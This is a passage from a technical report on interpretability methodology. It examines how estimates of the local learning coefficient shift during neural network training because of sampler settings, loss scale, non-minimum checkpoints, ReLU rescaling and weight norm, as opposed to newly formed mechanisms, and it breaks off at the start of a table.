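# What besides new mechanisms changes estimates of the local learning coefficient during training

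## What the estimate measures and what can shift it

The local learning coefficient (LLC) measures how tightly a neural network's loss constrains its parameters near a particular setting. The concept comes from singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics that Sumio Watanabe developed for models in which many parameter settings give the same predictions. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, adapted it to trained networks and supplied an estimator that runs on models of up to 100 million parameters. Researchers have since estimated the LLC at many points during training and taken a rise or fall to suggest that the network is forming or reorganising a mechanism. A mechanism here is a computation inside the network, carried by identifiable components, whose role a researcher can confirm by intervening on them.

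Besides new mechanisms, many things can change the curve of LLC estimates, including the size of the weights, the learning rate, normalization layers, the scale of the loss, the data and the estimator's settings. To see how, we have to distinguish the LLC as mathematicians define it from the estimate we compute.

### The exact coefficient

A neural network computes its predictions from adjustable numbers called parameters, or weights. Training changes them in small steps to lower the loss, which measures how badly the network predicts its data. A checkpoint is a saved copy of all the parameters at one step. The gradient is the slope of the loss at a given point in parameter space, and the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, describes how that slope changes. The eigenvalues of the Hessian are the curvatures. The larger the curvature in a direction, the more steeply the loss rises as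 the parameters move that way from a minimum. If a curvature is zero, the minimum is degenerate, and the loss in that direction may rise more slowly than a parabola or stay level.

The LLC quantifies degeneracy through volume. Take a minimum w* of the loss L and consider all nearby parameters whose loss exceeds L(w*) by less than a small tolerance δ. Their volume V(δ) shrinks as δ goes to zero, and Watanabe showed that it does so according to the law

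V(δ) ≈ c · δ^λ · (log 1/δ)^(m−1).

The exponent λ is the LLC, c is a constant, and m is the multiplicity, a whole number that equals 1 in the simplest cases. When m = 1, halving the tolerance divides the volume by 2^λ. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024) defines the LLC this way, as the number of extra bits of precision needed in the parameters when the tolerance halves.

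With one parameter, the LLC is the exponent of δ in the length of the interval where L < δ. If L = w², that length is 2δ^(1/2), so the LLC is 1/2. If L = w⁴, the length is 2δ^(1/4) and the LLC is 1/4. If the loss does not depend on w, the length stays the same as δ shrinks and the LLC is 0. When the loss is a sum of such terms in separate parameters, their LLCs add. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example w₁² + w₂⁴ + w₃⁴, which has an LLC of 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/4 = 1. A minimum with d parameters and no degeneracy has an LLC of d/2, so the LLC is something like half the number of parameters effectively in use.

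Steepness does not affect the exponent in this calculation. For L = ½μw², where μ is the curvature, the interval has length 2(2δ/μ)^(1/2). Increasing μ a hundredfold makes the interval ten times shorter at every tolerance, but this changes only the constant c, and the exponent stays at 1/2. For this reason, Hoogland and colleagues warn against picturing the LLC as the width of a basin. Lau and colleagues prove more generally that any smooth and invertible change of coordinates that preserves the loss also preserves the LLC, because it changes small volumes only by a bounded factor.

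Mathematicians know the exact local learning coefficient for few networks. Kurumadani (2026), in *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks*, derives bounds for networks with a single hidden layer and notes that each model generally needs its own analysis. Researchers studying realistic networks therefore rely on estimates, which they usually can't check against the true value.

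### The estimator and its sampler

Lau and colleagues replace the volume with an experiment: perturb the checkpoint at random and measure how much the loss goes up. The perturbed parameters come from the density

p(w) ∝ exp( −nβ·L(w) − (γ/2)·‖w − w*‖² ),

where L is now the average loss on n examples, and the estimated LLC is

λ̂ = nβ · ( average of L(w) − L(w*) ).

The factor β is an inverse temperature, a term from statistical physics. It always appears multiplied by n, so researchers tune the product nβ as a single setting. The localization strength γ sets how strongly a penalty keeps the samples near the checkpoint.

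A short calculation shows how this average is related to a volume exponent. If we leave out the penalty and define Z as the integral of exp(−nβ·(L(w) − L(w*))) over the neighbourhood, then for large nβ only parameters with a loss within about 1/nβ of the minimum contribute. Z therefore shrinks like their volume, which is proportional to (nβ)^(−λ) when m = 1. The derivative of log Z with respect to log nβ is −λ by this power law, and minus the right-hand side of the estimator by the definition of Z. The estimator therefore agrees with λ in the limit, but the two may differ at finite nβ and with the penalty restored. Lau and colleagues conjecture that the penalized version recovers the same coefficient under suitable conditions on γ, and leave the proof to later work.

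To draw the samples they use stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which starts at the checkpoint and repeats the step

Δw = (ε/2) · [ −nβ·∇L_m(w) + γ·(w* − w) ] + Gaussian noise of variance ε.

The first term in the brackets moves the parameters toward lower loss, using the gradient on a small random batch of m examples. The second pulls them back toward the checkpoint, and the noise moves them randomly. The step size ε controls the size of all three movements. A larger nβ gives the loss more weight relative to the noise and the penalty, so the samples respond to weaker constraints. A larger γ keeps the samples closer to w*. The samples also need enough steps to spread out. Researchers often discard the early steps as burn-in and average several independent runs, or chains, to reduce random error.

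Watanabe's theory suggests β = 1/log n, which for a million examples makes nβ about 72,000. Hoogland and colleagues found such a large value impractical because it requires a very small step size, and therefore long chains and large batches. They replaced n with the batch size. For a language model of about three million parameters, they used nβ = 21.7, γ = 100, ε = 0.001 and 20 chains of 200 steps each. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) describes the choice of nβ as a trade-off. A larger value lowers the bias and keeps the estimate local, but the samples move less and the random error grows. If the value is too small, the samples can cross into another basin.

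The best evidence that the method works comes from deep linear networks, which only multiply their input by a series of matrices. Their exact coefficients are known from theory, and Lau and colleagues' estimates closely followed these values over five orders of magnitude in model size. However, the theoretical values were the lowest possible at any global minimum, and the minima the researchers sampled could have had higher ones. Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025), in *From Global to Local*, removed this uncertainty by constructing minima whose coefficients they could compute.

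### One direction of known curvature

The simplest case already shows how far an estimate can depart from the exact value. Let u be the distance from the checkpoint along one direction, and let the loss be ½μu². The sampling density is proportional to exp(−½(nβμ + γ)u²), a Gaussian with mean zero and variance 1/(nβμ + γ). The average rise in loss is ½μ times that variance, and multiplying by nβ gives

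λ̂ = ½ · nβμ / (nβμ + γ).

The exact LLC is 1/2 for any curvature μ, but the estimate approaches 1/2 only when nβμ is much larger than γ. With nβ = 20 and γ = 100, close to the language-model settings above, a curvature of 0.5 gives an estimate of 10/110 of one half, or 0.045. A curvature of 5 gives 0.25, and a curvature of 50 gives 0.455. If a direction's curvature rises from 0.5 to 50 during training, the estimate therefore increases by about 0.41 even though the exact LLC doesn't change.

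A quadratic loss in many dimensions splits into such directions, one for each eigenvalue of the Hessian, and the estimate is the sum of their contributions. This sum is a soft count of the directions whose curvature exceeds γ/nβ. That threshold is 4.6 for the settings Hoogland and colleagues used on the language model, and 0.2 for those they used on a second transformer, which learned linear regression from examples in its input (nβ = 66.7, γ = 13.3). Because the thresholds differ, comparing the sizes of the two models' estimates has little meaning.

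Each direction can contribute at most one half to the estimate, so the estimate does not simply follow the largest curvatures. In the regression model, the trace of the Hessian and its top eigenvalues began to fall at around step 20,000 while the estimated LLC was still rising, which rules out treating the estimate as a stand-in for the sharpest curvature. The formula allows these opposite movements because steep directions are already close to the one-half limit, and changes among moderately curved directions matter more.

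For any loss landscape, multiplying the loss by a constant a has the same effect on the estimate as multiplying nβ by a, because the inverse temperature enters the density, the estimator and the SGLD step only in the product nβ·L. The exact LLC does not change, since rescaling the loss changes the tolerance by a fixed factor and leaves the exponent the same. In the example, multiplying the loss by ten raises the contribution of the direction with curvature 5 from 0.25 to 0.455. Anything in training that alters the overall scale of the loss around a checkpoint can therefore act like a change in inverse temperature, and so change the resolution of the estimate, even when nβ is held fixed.

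### Checkpoints that are not minima

All of this assumes that the checkpoint is a minimum. During training it rarely is, and the exact LLC is then not even defined there. The estimator still returns a number. To see what becomes of it, add a slope g, so that the loss along the direction is gu + ½μu². The density remains Gaussian with the same variance, but its centre moves downhill to −nβg/(nβμ + γ). Working out the average loss as before gives the earlier expression minus a new term:

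λ̂ = ½ · nβμ / (nβμ + γ) − (nβ)²g² · (γ + ½nβμ) / (nβμ + γ)².

With nβ = 20, γ = 100, μ = 5 and g = 0.5, the new term is 100 · 150 / 40,000 = 0.375, and the estimate drops from 0.25 to −0.125, which is impossible for a volume exponent. The effect is largest in directions with low curvature, because curvature limits the drift.

| Curvature μ | Exact LLC at a minimum | Estimate at a minimum | Estimate, loss multiplied by 10 | Estimate with slope 0.5 |
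|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.045 | 0.25 | −0.822 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.455 | −0.125 |
| 50 | 0.5 | 0.455 | 0.495 | 0.405 |

(All estimates use nβ = 20 and γ = 100; the last column keeps the original scale of the loss.)

The slope term grows with the square of the gradient. If the gradient falls late in training, for instance because the learning rate drops and the parameters settle closer to the bottom of a valley in the loss, that would by itself raise the estimate. Negative estimates occur in practice. *Statistical Learning Analysis of Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2026), which studies networks that learn to satisfy differential equations, interprets a negative value as a sign that the samples covered a sizeable region of lower loss and that the checkpoint was therefore not a true minimum.

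With strong enough localization, Hoogland and colleagues got stable LLC estimates throughout training, as earlier work on small models had. In an appendix, they call it quite surprising that the estimator works far from a minimum, where the samples should move toward lower loss. They consider a theoretical explanation an open problem, but suggest that the procedure may be measuring the LLC of a different landscape, one in which the current parameters are at a critical point.

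Chen and Murfet (2025) offer a partial answer in *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients*. They break the distribution of text into patterns ordered by strength and prove, under assumptions about the model's gradients, that the estimate barely responds to the weakest patterns. A checkpoint could then be far from a minimum for the full data but close to one for the data without those patterns, which is what the estimate mostly depends on. Their theorem requires nβ times a bound on the curvature to be smaller than γ. By the one-dimensional formula, every quadratic direction then contributes less than 0.25 out of a possible 0.5. The result therefore covers a regime in which the penalty outweighs the loss, which makes a stable estimate easier to get but less informative.

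Choosing γ involves the same tension. Lau and colleagues recommend values between 1 and 10 when chains run into problems, and warn that a much larger γ can overwhelm the gradient and make the sampler insensitive to the local geometry. Hoogland and colleagues used 100 and 300 for their language models. In the example with a slope, raising γ from 100 to 1,000 moves the estimate from −0.125 to −0.041, which looks better only because both terms of the estimate have shrunk towards zero. A steady curve across training is therefore weak evidence that the estimates are close to any exact coefficient.

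*Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) avoids this difficulty by replacing the loss with a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the perturbed network's predictions depart from the original's. The divergence is zero at the checkpoint and never negative, so every checkpoint is a minimum and needs no localizing penalty. However, the resulting estimate measures a different quantity: how tightly the parameters fix the network's current behaviour, right or wrong, rather than its fit to the data.

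### How the sampler fails

The formulas so far describe a perfect sampler. SGLD takes finite steps for a finite time, and it goes wrong in recognisable ways.

If the step size is too large, the chain diverges. In the quadratic example without a slope, each step multiplies u by 1 − ½ε(nβμ + γ) and adds noise. The variance settles at its ideal value multiplied by 1/(1 − ¼ε(nβμ + γ)), but once ε(nβμ + γ) reaches 4, it never settles. The estimate can be wrong well before that point without any visible sign of failure. For example, with ε = 0.001 and a curvature of 50, the estimate is 0.627, which is above both the ideal value of 0.455 and the exact value.

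A step size ε that is too small makes the LLC estimate too low if the chain stops before the samples have spread to their full range. The samples start at the checkpoint, where the measured rise in loss is zero, and need roughly 1/(ε(nβμ + γ)) steps to spread that far. Lau and colleagues advise running the chain until its loss is flat, because even a slow upward drift can mean a serious underestimate. To check the step size, they suggest computing how often a stricter sampler, one that rejects inaccurate steps, would have accepted the moves, and aiming for an average acceptance rate between 0.9 and 0.95.

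The remaining common failure occurs when the localization is too weak, so the chain escapes to parameters with a lower loss than the checkpoint and the estimate turns negative. Lau and colleagues note that this can happen even when the checkpoint is a local minimum, if the chain can reach a lower one.

These failures are a particular problem for a curve over training, because comparable estimates require the same settings at every checkpoint. Hoogland and colleagues ran their main sweep over settings on checkpoints from the end of training. They then tested the result on some earlier checkpoints, because they had found that settings that behave well at the end can diverge early on, when the geometry is more complex. The stability condition explains how this happens. At nβ = 20, γ = 100 and ε = 0.001, the sampler is stable for curvatures up to 195. If the steepest direction has a curvature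 of 50 at the last checkpoint and 200 at an early one, the sampler is stable at the last checkpoint but diverges at the early one. A localization that holds the chain near a late checkpoint may also be too weak at an early one, where the loss still slopes steeply. Lau and colleagues kept one calibration for each set of runs in their image classifier experiments and removed divergent and negative estimates by hand. They report that such cases were rare and widened the error bars without changing the curves.

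Hitchcock and Hoogland tested five samplers against known coefficients and found that plain SGLD can return plausible but wrong values with no obvious warning, whereas divergence is detectable. A preconditioned version, which gives each parameter its own step size, failed conspicuously when they set the step too large. Plain SGLD's estimates were accurate at typical minima of deep linear networks but consistently too low at the most degenerate ones. Those minima have the lowest exact LLC, so if a network moved from a typical minimum to a highly degenerate one, the estimate would fall by more than the true LLC. No theorem rules out such errors. The existing proofs that SGLD converges assume that the gradient grows at most linearly with distance, and Hitchcock and Hoogland show that deep linear networks with two or more layers violate this assumption.

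### Changes without a new mechanism

In this report, a change in the estimated LLC is non-mechanistic if no new mechanism accounts for it. The term covers several quite different situations.

An estimation artefact is a change in the estimate while the exact LLC stays the same. Examples include the steepening quadratic direction, a rescaled loss, and a sampler step size that suits one checkpoint better than another. Strictly, this definition applies only where the exact LLC exists. Away from minima, it has to be broadened to cover effects such as the slope term, which arise because the loss slopes at the checkpoint and don't correspond to any volume exponent.

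In a degeneracy change without a new mechanism, the exact LLC changes while the network keeps computing the same thing in the same way. Hitchcock and Hoogland's deep linear networks show that this is possible, because two sets of matrices can have the same product, and so the same outputs, but different exact LLCs. A smaller example shows how this differs from an artefact, in which the estimate changes but the exact LLC does not. Suppose a model predicts w₁·w₂²·x, the correct answer is always zero, and the loss is w₁²w₂⁴. Every point with w₁ = 0 is a perfect solution, with an exact LLC of 1/2 if w₂ is not zero and 1/4 if it is. If w₁ stays at 0 while w₂ shrinks from 1 to 0, as it might under a penalty on large weights, the model's output is zero throughout. At nβ = 20 and γ = 100, the estimate falls from about 0.14 to about 0.015 as w₂ goes from 1 to 0.5, although the exact LLC stays at 1/2.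 The exact LLC drops only when w₂ reaches 0, and by then the estimate is already close to zero.

The third possibility is that an existing mechanism grows stronger. The components and the computation stay the same, but their output has a larger effect on the predictions, so disturbing them raises the loss more. If a component's output doubles in scale, the curvature of a squared-error loss in the weights that feed it quadruples. In the running example, a rise in curvature from 5 to 20 increases the estimate from 0.25 to 0.4. The exact LLC may well stay at 1/2, in which case the shift also meets the strict definition of an artefact. It still deserves separate treatment because the network's behaviour has changed, and the estimate reflects a real development in the network even though no new computation has formed.

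Each explanation needs a different test. To check for an artefact, a researcher can vary the sampler's settings, or change the weights in a way that leaves every output the same, and see whether the estimate changes. To tell a strengthened mechanism from a new one, the researcher has to intervene on the model, typically by ablating a component at checkpoints before and after the estimate changes. Ablation means removing or replacing the component's output to see how much the predictions depend on it. If the component already did the same job at the earlier checkpoint, no new mechanism has formed.

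The distinction matters in practice because researchers often use the LLC curve to decide where to look. Hoogland and colleagues divided training into stages at the plateaus of the curve, then searched each stage for changes in structure and behaviour. Someone who does the same with a larger model, and has less idea of what to expect, could spend a long time looking for a new mechanism when the curve moved only because the size of the weights drifted. They could also miss a new mechanism, because a downward drift in the estimate can cancel the rise the mechanism would have caused.

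The size of a change in the estimate is not enough to tell whether a new mechanism has formed. In the language model, the estimate rose by 26.4 and then by 22.5 as the network learned which tokens (words or pieces of words) commonly follow one another. It fell by 1.57 as attention heads that look at the previous token formed, and rose by 8.62 as induction heads, which continue repeated sequences, formed on top of them. In the last stage, Hoogland and colleagues found no significant change in the network, yet the estimate rose by 1.77, slightly more than it had fallen when the previous-token heads formed.

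## ReLU networks rescaled without changing their output

One test for an estimation artefact is to change a network's weights without changing its outputs. This is easiest in networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs). A ReLU leaves a positive input unchanged and turns a negative one into zero, so multiplying its input by a positive number α multiplies its output by α. If we multiply the weights and biases feeding a layer of ReLUs by α and divide the weights applied to the layer's output by α, the two factors cancel and the network computes the same function.

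### The objection to flatness measures

Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) used this symmetry in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* to challenge the popular idea that networks generalize well when training ends in a flat minimum. Multiplying one layer by α and dividing the next by α divides the second derivatives within the first of these layers by α² and multiplies those within the next by α². Any minimum with a non-zero Hessian therefore has an equivalent network whose largest curvature is arbitrarily large, so a flatness score based on curvature can rate the same function as either flat or sharp.

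Rescaling also makes volume a poor measure of flatness. One older definition uses the volume of the connected region around a minimum where the loss stays within a fixed tolerance. Dinh and colleagues prove that in a ReLU network with one hidden layer, this volume is infinite at every minimum where neither layer is zero. Their proof takes a small box of parameters around the minimum, all within the tolerance, and rescales it repeatedly. If the two layers have the same number of weights, each rescaled box keeps its volume, and infinitely many fit in the region without overlapping. If they don't, rescaling in one direction makes the volume of a single box grow without limit.

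*Positively Scale-Invariant Flatness of ReLU Neural Networks* (2019) extends the objection to the average rise in loss under random weight noise of a fixed size, which is close to what the LLC estimator measures. Some measures avoid the problem. *Relative Flatness and Generalization* (2020), for example, proves that its curvature-based measure does not change when whole layers or single neurons are rescaled.

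The exact LLC also avoids this objection, because it counts only parameters near the minimum, and rescaling is a smooth, invertible change of coordinates that preserves it. Lau and colleagues stress that this holds only in the limit of zero tolerance, because rescaling does change the volume at any fixed tolerance. An estimate at finite nβ has a tolerance of roughly 1/nβ, so the objection can apply to the estimate even though it does not apply to the exact LLC.

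### Two weights whose product is one

A simple example is a model that multiplies its input by a and then by b, with the loss L = ½(ab − 1)². A single ReLU with incoming weight a and outgoing weight b computes the same function when a and the input are positive. The loss is zero wherever ab = 1, and the solutions with positive weights are a = α and b = 1/α for α > 0.

The exact LLC is 1/2 at every point of this curve. Wherever a is not zero, we can smoothly and invertibly change coordinates to a and the product s = ab, and the loss becomes ½(s − 1)². The s coordinate contributes 1/2 to the LLC, and a contributes nothing because the loss doesn't depend on it.

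The curvature, however, depends on α. Moving along the solution curve leaves the loss at zero, so one eigenvalue of the Hessian is zero. The other is a² + b² = α² + 1/α², which equals 2 at α = 1 and about 100 at α = 10. With nβ = 20 and γ = 100, the formula for a quadratic loss gives an estimate of ½ · 40/140 = 0.14 at α = 1 and ½ · 2,000/2,100 = 0.48 at α = 10. The estimate more than triples even though the model's output is the same for every input.

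Training can move a network along such a curve. Weight decay, a penalty on the sum of squared weights, would pull this model from α = 10 toward α = 1, where a² + b² is smallest. The estimate would fall from 0.48 to 0.14, and someone who saw only the estimates might conclude that the network had found a simpler solution.

A real sampler adds its own error. At a step size of ε = 0.001, the variance correction for finite steps barely changes the estimate at α = 1 but doubles it at α = 10, and the chain diverges beyond α ≈ 14.

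| α | Non-zero curvature | Exact LLC | Estimate, ideal sampler | Estimate, SGLD with ε = 0.001 | Estimate, ideal sampler, penalty scaled to the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| 3 | 9.1 | 0.5 | 0.32 | 0.35 | 0.14 |
| 10 | 100 | 0.5 | 0.48 | 1.00 | 0.14 |
| 30 | 900 | 0.5 | 0.50 | diverges | 0.14 |

(All estimates use nβ = 20, γ = 100 and the quadratic approximation.)

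For the last column, we write a = α(1 + x) and b = (1 + y)/α, so that x and y measure each weight's displacement as a fraction of its size, and we penalize x² + y² instead of the raw distances. Near the solution, the loss is then ½(x + y)² for any α, so the estimate no longer depends on the scale of the weights. The estimate is still far from 1/2 because the penalty remains strong compared with the loss.

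### Matching the step sizes by hand

Furman and Lau (2024), in *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale*, tested the estimator against Dinh and colleagues' objection. They rescaled two adjacent layers by α in small ReLU networks of several sizes, varying α over eight orders of magnitude. The estimated LLC stayed constant up to statistical error, and the error bars over repeated SGLD runs were small.

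Furman and Lau got this result with preconditioning. A single step size for all parameters would have had to be impractically small because of the steepest directions, so they set the step sizes by hand from the α they had just applied. If a layer's weights shrink by a factor of α, good parameters in that layer lie α times closer together, so the random noise must shrink by α too. Since ε is the variance of the noise, the layer's step size must be divided by α², and the next layer's must be multiplied by α².

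The paper prints the reciprocals of these factors. If the sampler had used those, it would have taken the largest steps in the steepest layer, and the chains would have diverged at extreme values of α. The estimates were stable, so the printed matrix is probably an error and the code probably used the correct one.

In an ordinary trained network, α is unknown and every hidden unit has its own scale. Furman and Lau acknowledge that in practice the sampler would have to learn its step sizes as it runs. Lau and colleagues, who reprint the experiment, call it a specific case that is easy to test and say they did not test invariance in general.

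The localization penalty is a further difficulty because the step-size matrix does not rescale it. In the published update rule, the matrix multiplies both the loss gradient and the pull back toward the checkpoint, and it sets the variance of the noise. A fixed matrix used this way changes how fast the chain moves in each direction, but with small steps the chain still samples the same density, in which the penalty has the same γ for every weight.

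If we translate the chain back into the original network's weights, correctly matched steps leave the loss gradient and noise the same as before rescaling, but the penalty's strength changes from γ to γ/α² in the layer whose weights were divided by α, and to γα² in the next layer. Any range of α spanning eight orders of magnitude includes a value that is at least 10,000 or at most 1/10,000, so at one end of the range the penalty on one layer is at least 100 million times γ.

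Furman and Lau don't give γ for this test. If it was 1, as in their other experiments, and the step size was 10⁻⁵, which they used for another small ReLU network, the product of step size and penalty strength would be at least 1,000, far above the stability limit of 4. A much smaller step would keep the chain stable but nearly freeze one layer, and the estimate should then fall. Constant estimates are therefore hard to explain unless γ was negligible or the code rescaled the penalty along with the step sizes. In either case, the experiment supports invariance for an estimator whose penalty is negligible or rescaled, whereas studies of training often use γ = 100 or more.

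### Networks whose coefficients are known

An estimate can be invariant and still be wrong, as the last column of the table shows, so accuracy needs a separate test. Furman and Lau compared SGLD with a slower sampler that uses the full dataset for each gradient and rejects inaccurate steps. On a ReLU network with two hidden layers of twenty units, their estimates agreed for datasets of 100 to 100,000 examples. This suggests that small batches and finite steps caused little error in that network. But both samplers target the same density, so the comparison can't reveal an error that the penalty causes.

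Researchers can check LLC estimates against exact values in deep linear networks. These networks also have a larger version of the ReLU symmetry, because inserting an invertible matrix and its inverse between any two layers leaves the output unchanged. Hitchcock and Hoogland used these changes of basis to generate two kinds of perfect solution. Their "special" parameters have the lowest LLC of any solution to the task, which they could compute by formula for networks of up to about 100 million parameters. Their "generic" parameters are arbitrary solutions, usually less degenerate. Computing the exact LLC of a generic solution requires solving a series of integer optimization problems, which limited these networks to about 10,000 parameters.

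They compared five samplers:

- plain SGLD;
- SGLD with RMSProp preconditioning, which divides each parameter's step size by the typical size of its recent gradients;
- an SGLD variant modelled on the Adam optimizer, which also averages the gradients themselves;
- stochastic gradient Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which gives the samples momentum and friction;
- a related method, the stochastic gradient Nosé–Hoover thermostat, which adjusts the friction as it runs.

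At special parameters, each sampler had an average error near zero for some step size. But with plain SGLD, a large share of the chains diverged at the step sizes where the average error was smallest. The RMSProp and Adam variants were accurate over a wider range of step sizes, and their estimates varied less. They also ranked networks by LLC more accurately, which matters more for a curve over training than the absolute values do.

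Hitchcock and Hoogland prefer RMSProp to Adam because RMSProp's failures are easy to notice. When the step size is too large, its estimates jump to orders of magnitude above d/2, the highest value an LLC can have. Adam's estimates get worse gradually, with no obvious sign of a problem in the loss recorded during sampling.

RMSProp and the Adam variant consistently gave estimates that were too high at generic parameters. If a network moved from a generic solution to a special one during training, RMSProp could therefore exaggerate the fall in the estimate by overestimating the starting value. Plain SGLD also exaggerates the fall, but by underestimating the final value. With RMSProp, the estimate would change in the right direction, but the size of the change would depend partly on the choice of sampler.

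### What adaptive steps can correct

Plain SGLD uses one step size for all directions, and the steepest direction limits how large it can be. If curvatures differ by a factor of 10,000 and the penalty is weak, exploring the flattest direction takes about 10,000 times as many steps as exploring the steepest. This helps explain why Furman and Lau had to change the step size with model size, from 5 × 10⁻⁷ at a thousand parameters to 2 × 10⁻⁸ at 100 million. Even among networks of similar size, the same setting worked much better for some than for others, and some chains diverged.

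RMSProp narrows this range automatically but corrects only part of a rescaling. In the two-weight model at α = 10, the gradient for b is always about 100 times the gradient for a, so RMSProp makes the step size for a about 100 times that for b. An exact correction, like the one Furman and Lau set by hand, needs a ratio of 10,000. The adaptive sampler handles rescaling far better than plain SGLD, but it can still become slow or unstable when the scales of the weights grow further apart.

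Adaptive step sizes also don't change the penalty. In Hitchcock and Hoogland's pseudocode, as in Furman and Lau's update rule, the step size multiplies both the loss gradient and the penalty's pull toward the checkpoint. An ideal preconditioned sampler would therefore still return 0.14 at α = 1 and 0.48 at α = 10. The practice continues in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026), which combines adaptive step sizes with a penalty of equal strength on every parameter.

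In principle, a researcher can remedy this by scaling the penalty to the weights, which makes the estimate invariant to rescaling. Another option is to make nβ so large compared with γ that the penalty has a negligible effect, which also brings the estimate close to the exact LLC.

### From linear networks to transformers

The benchmark on deep linear networks uses the second approach. It keeps the large nβ that Watanabe's theory suggests, about 72,000, and sets γ to 1, so the soft threshold γ/nβ is about 0.000014. In the two-weight model, these settings would give an ideal estimate within 0.00001 of 1/2 at every α. The threshold for Hoogland and colleagues' language model was 4.6, more than 300,000 times higher. Good results on the benchmark show that a sampler can explore a degenerate landscape when the penalty is weak, but they are little evidence about estimates that the penalty largely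 determines.

The benchmark probably also leaves out badly unbalanced networks. Hitchcock and Hoogland chose their random changes of basis so that the resulting weights would be numerically well behaved, which presumably excludes rescalings as extreme as those Furman and Lau applied.

Hitchcock and Hoogland tested the samplers on a four-layer attention-only transformer, estimating the LLC of single attention heads over training. RMSProp gave similar curves across a range of step sizes, but plain SGLD did not. RMSProp also produced fewer spikes in the loss. They point out that no exact value exists for comparison, so they could judge only stability and consistency. This test would not detect an artefact caused by the penalty, because the artefact would appear in the same way at every step size.

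Varying the penalty strength γ is more informative. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* kept one trained model fixed and changed only the sampler's settings. At several step sizes, the estimate had a log-linear relationship with γ and did not settle at a value independent of the penalty. *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes* (2026) accordingly treats the localization radius as a choice of scale and recommends estimating at several radii to see which features of a curve persist, since a curve at one radius combines the effects of the geometry, the penalty and any slope at the checkpoint.

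Known coefficients remain useful for choosing a sampler. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) selected its sampler settings by matching the known LLCs of deep linear networks, and confirmed that RMSProp beat plain SGLD. But it applied those settings to the same kind of network. Moving to a transformer changes the weight sizes, gradient noise and loss shape all at once. In a language model with a billion parameters, *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026) found that the sampler's noise was far larger than the loss gradient and moved the weights by several times their typical size.

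Transformers also have rescaling symmetries. An attention head compares tokens using the product of a query matrix and a key matrix, so multiplying one by α and dividing the other by α (along with any biases) leaves its attention pattern unchanged. Normalization layers add a different kind of scale invariance. Lau and colleagues could not calibrate their estimates for an image classifier either, and they suggest comparing relative values between models that share a context. Checkpoints from a single training run seem to fit that description, but the balance between their layers can drift, and an unscaled penalty makes the estimate depend on that balance.

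## Modular addition: the estimate and the weight norm move together

The estimate depends on the size of the weights, which matters most when the weights change size during the event a researcher wants to study. This happens in networks that learn modular addition. The network receives two whole numbers a and b between 0 and p − 1, where p is a prime, and has to predict the remainder after dividing a + b by p. With p = 53, the answer to 30 + 40 is 17. There are only p² possible pairs, so researchers train the network on some of them and test it on the rest.

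Small networks trained on modular addition often memorize the training pairs early but learn to answer the held-out pairs only much later. Researchers call this late jump grokking. *Progress measures for grokking* (2023) traced it to circuits that represent the numbers as waves of a few frequencies and combine them using a trigonometric identity. A new mechanism therefore forms, but it may not account for all of the change in the estimated LLC.

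The weight norm changes in the same period. *Omnigrok* (Liu, Michaud and Tegmark, 2022) compared the loss at different weight norms and found that the training loss is low at any large enough norm, while the test loss is low only in a middle range. *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (Truong, Doan and colleagues, 2026) tracked the norm during training and found that it rose while the network memorized, then fell under weight decay. The network grokked as the norm fell, and the wave-like features grew during the same time.

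In a short experiment posted online, a researcher estimated the LLC of a small grokking network throughout training. The sampler used only training data, yet the estimate closely followed the test loss. A reader asked whether a cruder measure such as the weight norm would have done as well, and the norm's curve looked much the same. The follow-up concluded that the LLC and the norm measure essentially the same thing in this setup, but not in general. In Hoogland and colleagues' regression transformer, for instance, the estimate falls in some later stages while the norm rises.

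Theory gives no general reason for the estimate and the weight norm to move together. In Watanabe's framework, the free energy of a region of parameters (the negative logarithm of its total Bayesian weight) grows with the number of examples n as nL + λ log n, where λ is the LLC. If the prior over the weights is Gaussian, the squared norm affects the free energy only through a term that does not grow with n.

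A toy model in *The Geometry of Grokking* (2025) shows how the weight norm can change while the estimate stays the same. The model predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and is trained on a single example, 1 + 1 = 2. It first reaches weights of about (0, 2), and weight decay then moves it along the line w₁ + w₂ = 2 to about (1, 1), where it can add any two numbers. The squared norm falls from 4 to 2, and the test loss falls with it. With a squared-error loss, the curvature across the line is the same at every point, so neither the exact LLC nor the estimate changes.

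### Larger weights make the cross-entropy loss flatter

Classifiers usually train on the cross-entropy loss, −log q, where q is the probability the network gives to the correct answer. The network computes a score, or logit, for each possible answer and converts the scores to probabilities. The margin m is the correct answer's logit minus the highest other logit. With two classes, q = 1/(1 + e^(−m)), so the loss is log(1 + e^(−m)). The network's answer is correct when m is positive, but the loss keeps falling as m grows. Once the network classifies every example correctly, it can lower the loss further by enlarging its weights, without changing any answer.

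The second derivative of this loss with respect to the margin is q(1 − q). Raising the margin from 2 to 4 raises q from 0.881 to 0.982, which cuts q(1 − q) to about a sixth, from 0.105 to 0.018.

The curvature in a direction of weight space is roughly q(1 − q) times the squared sensitivity of the margin to a step in that direction. In a two-layer ReLU network without biases, multiplying every weight by √2 doubles every logit and also doubles the squared sensitivities. Doubling the logits lowers q(1 − q) from 0.105 to 0.018, so the curvature falls to 2 × 0.018/0.105, or about 0.34, of what it was.

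Suppose a direction raises the margins of half the examples and lowers those of the other half by the same amount, so the loss has no slope along it. Suppose also that the squared sensitivity is 4 when all margins are 2. The table shows this direction's contribution to an ideal estimate with nβ = 30 and γ = 5.

| Margin | Weights, relative to margin 2 | Loss | q(1 − q) | Squared sensitivity | Curvature | Contribution to the estimate |
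|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
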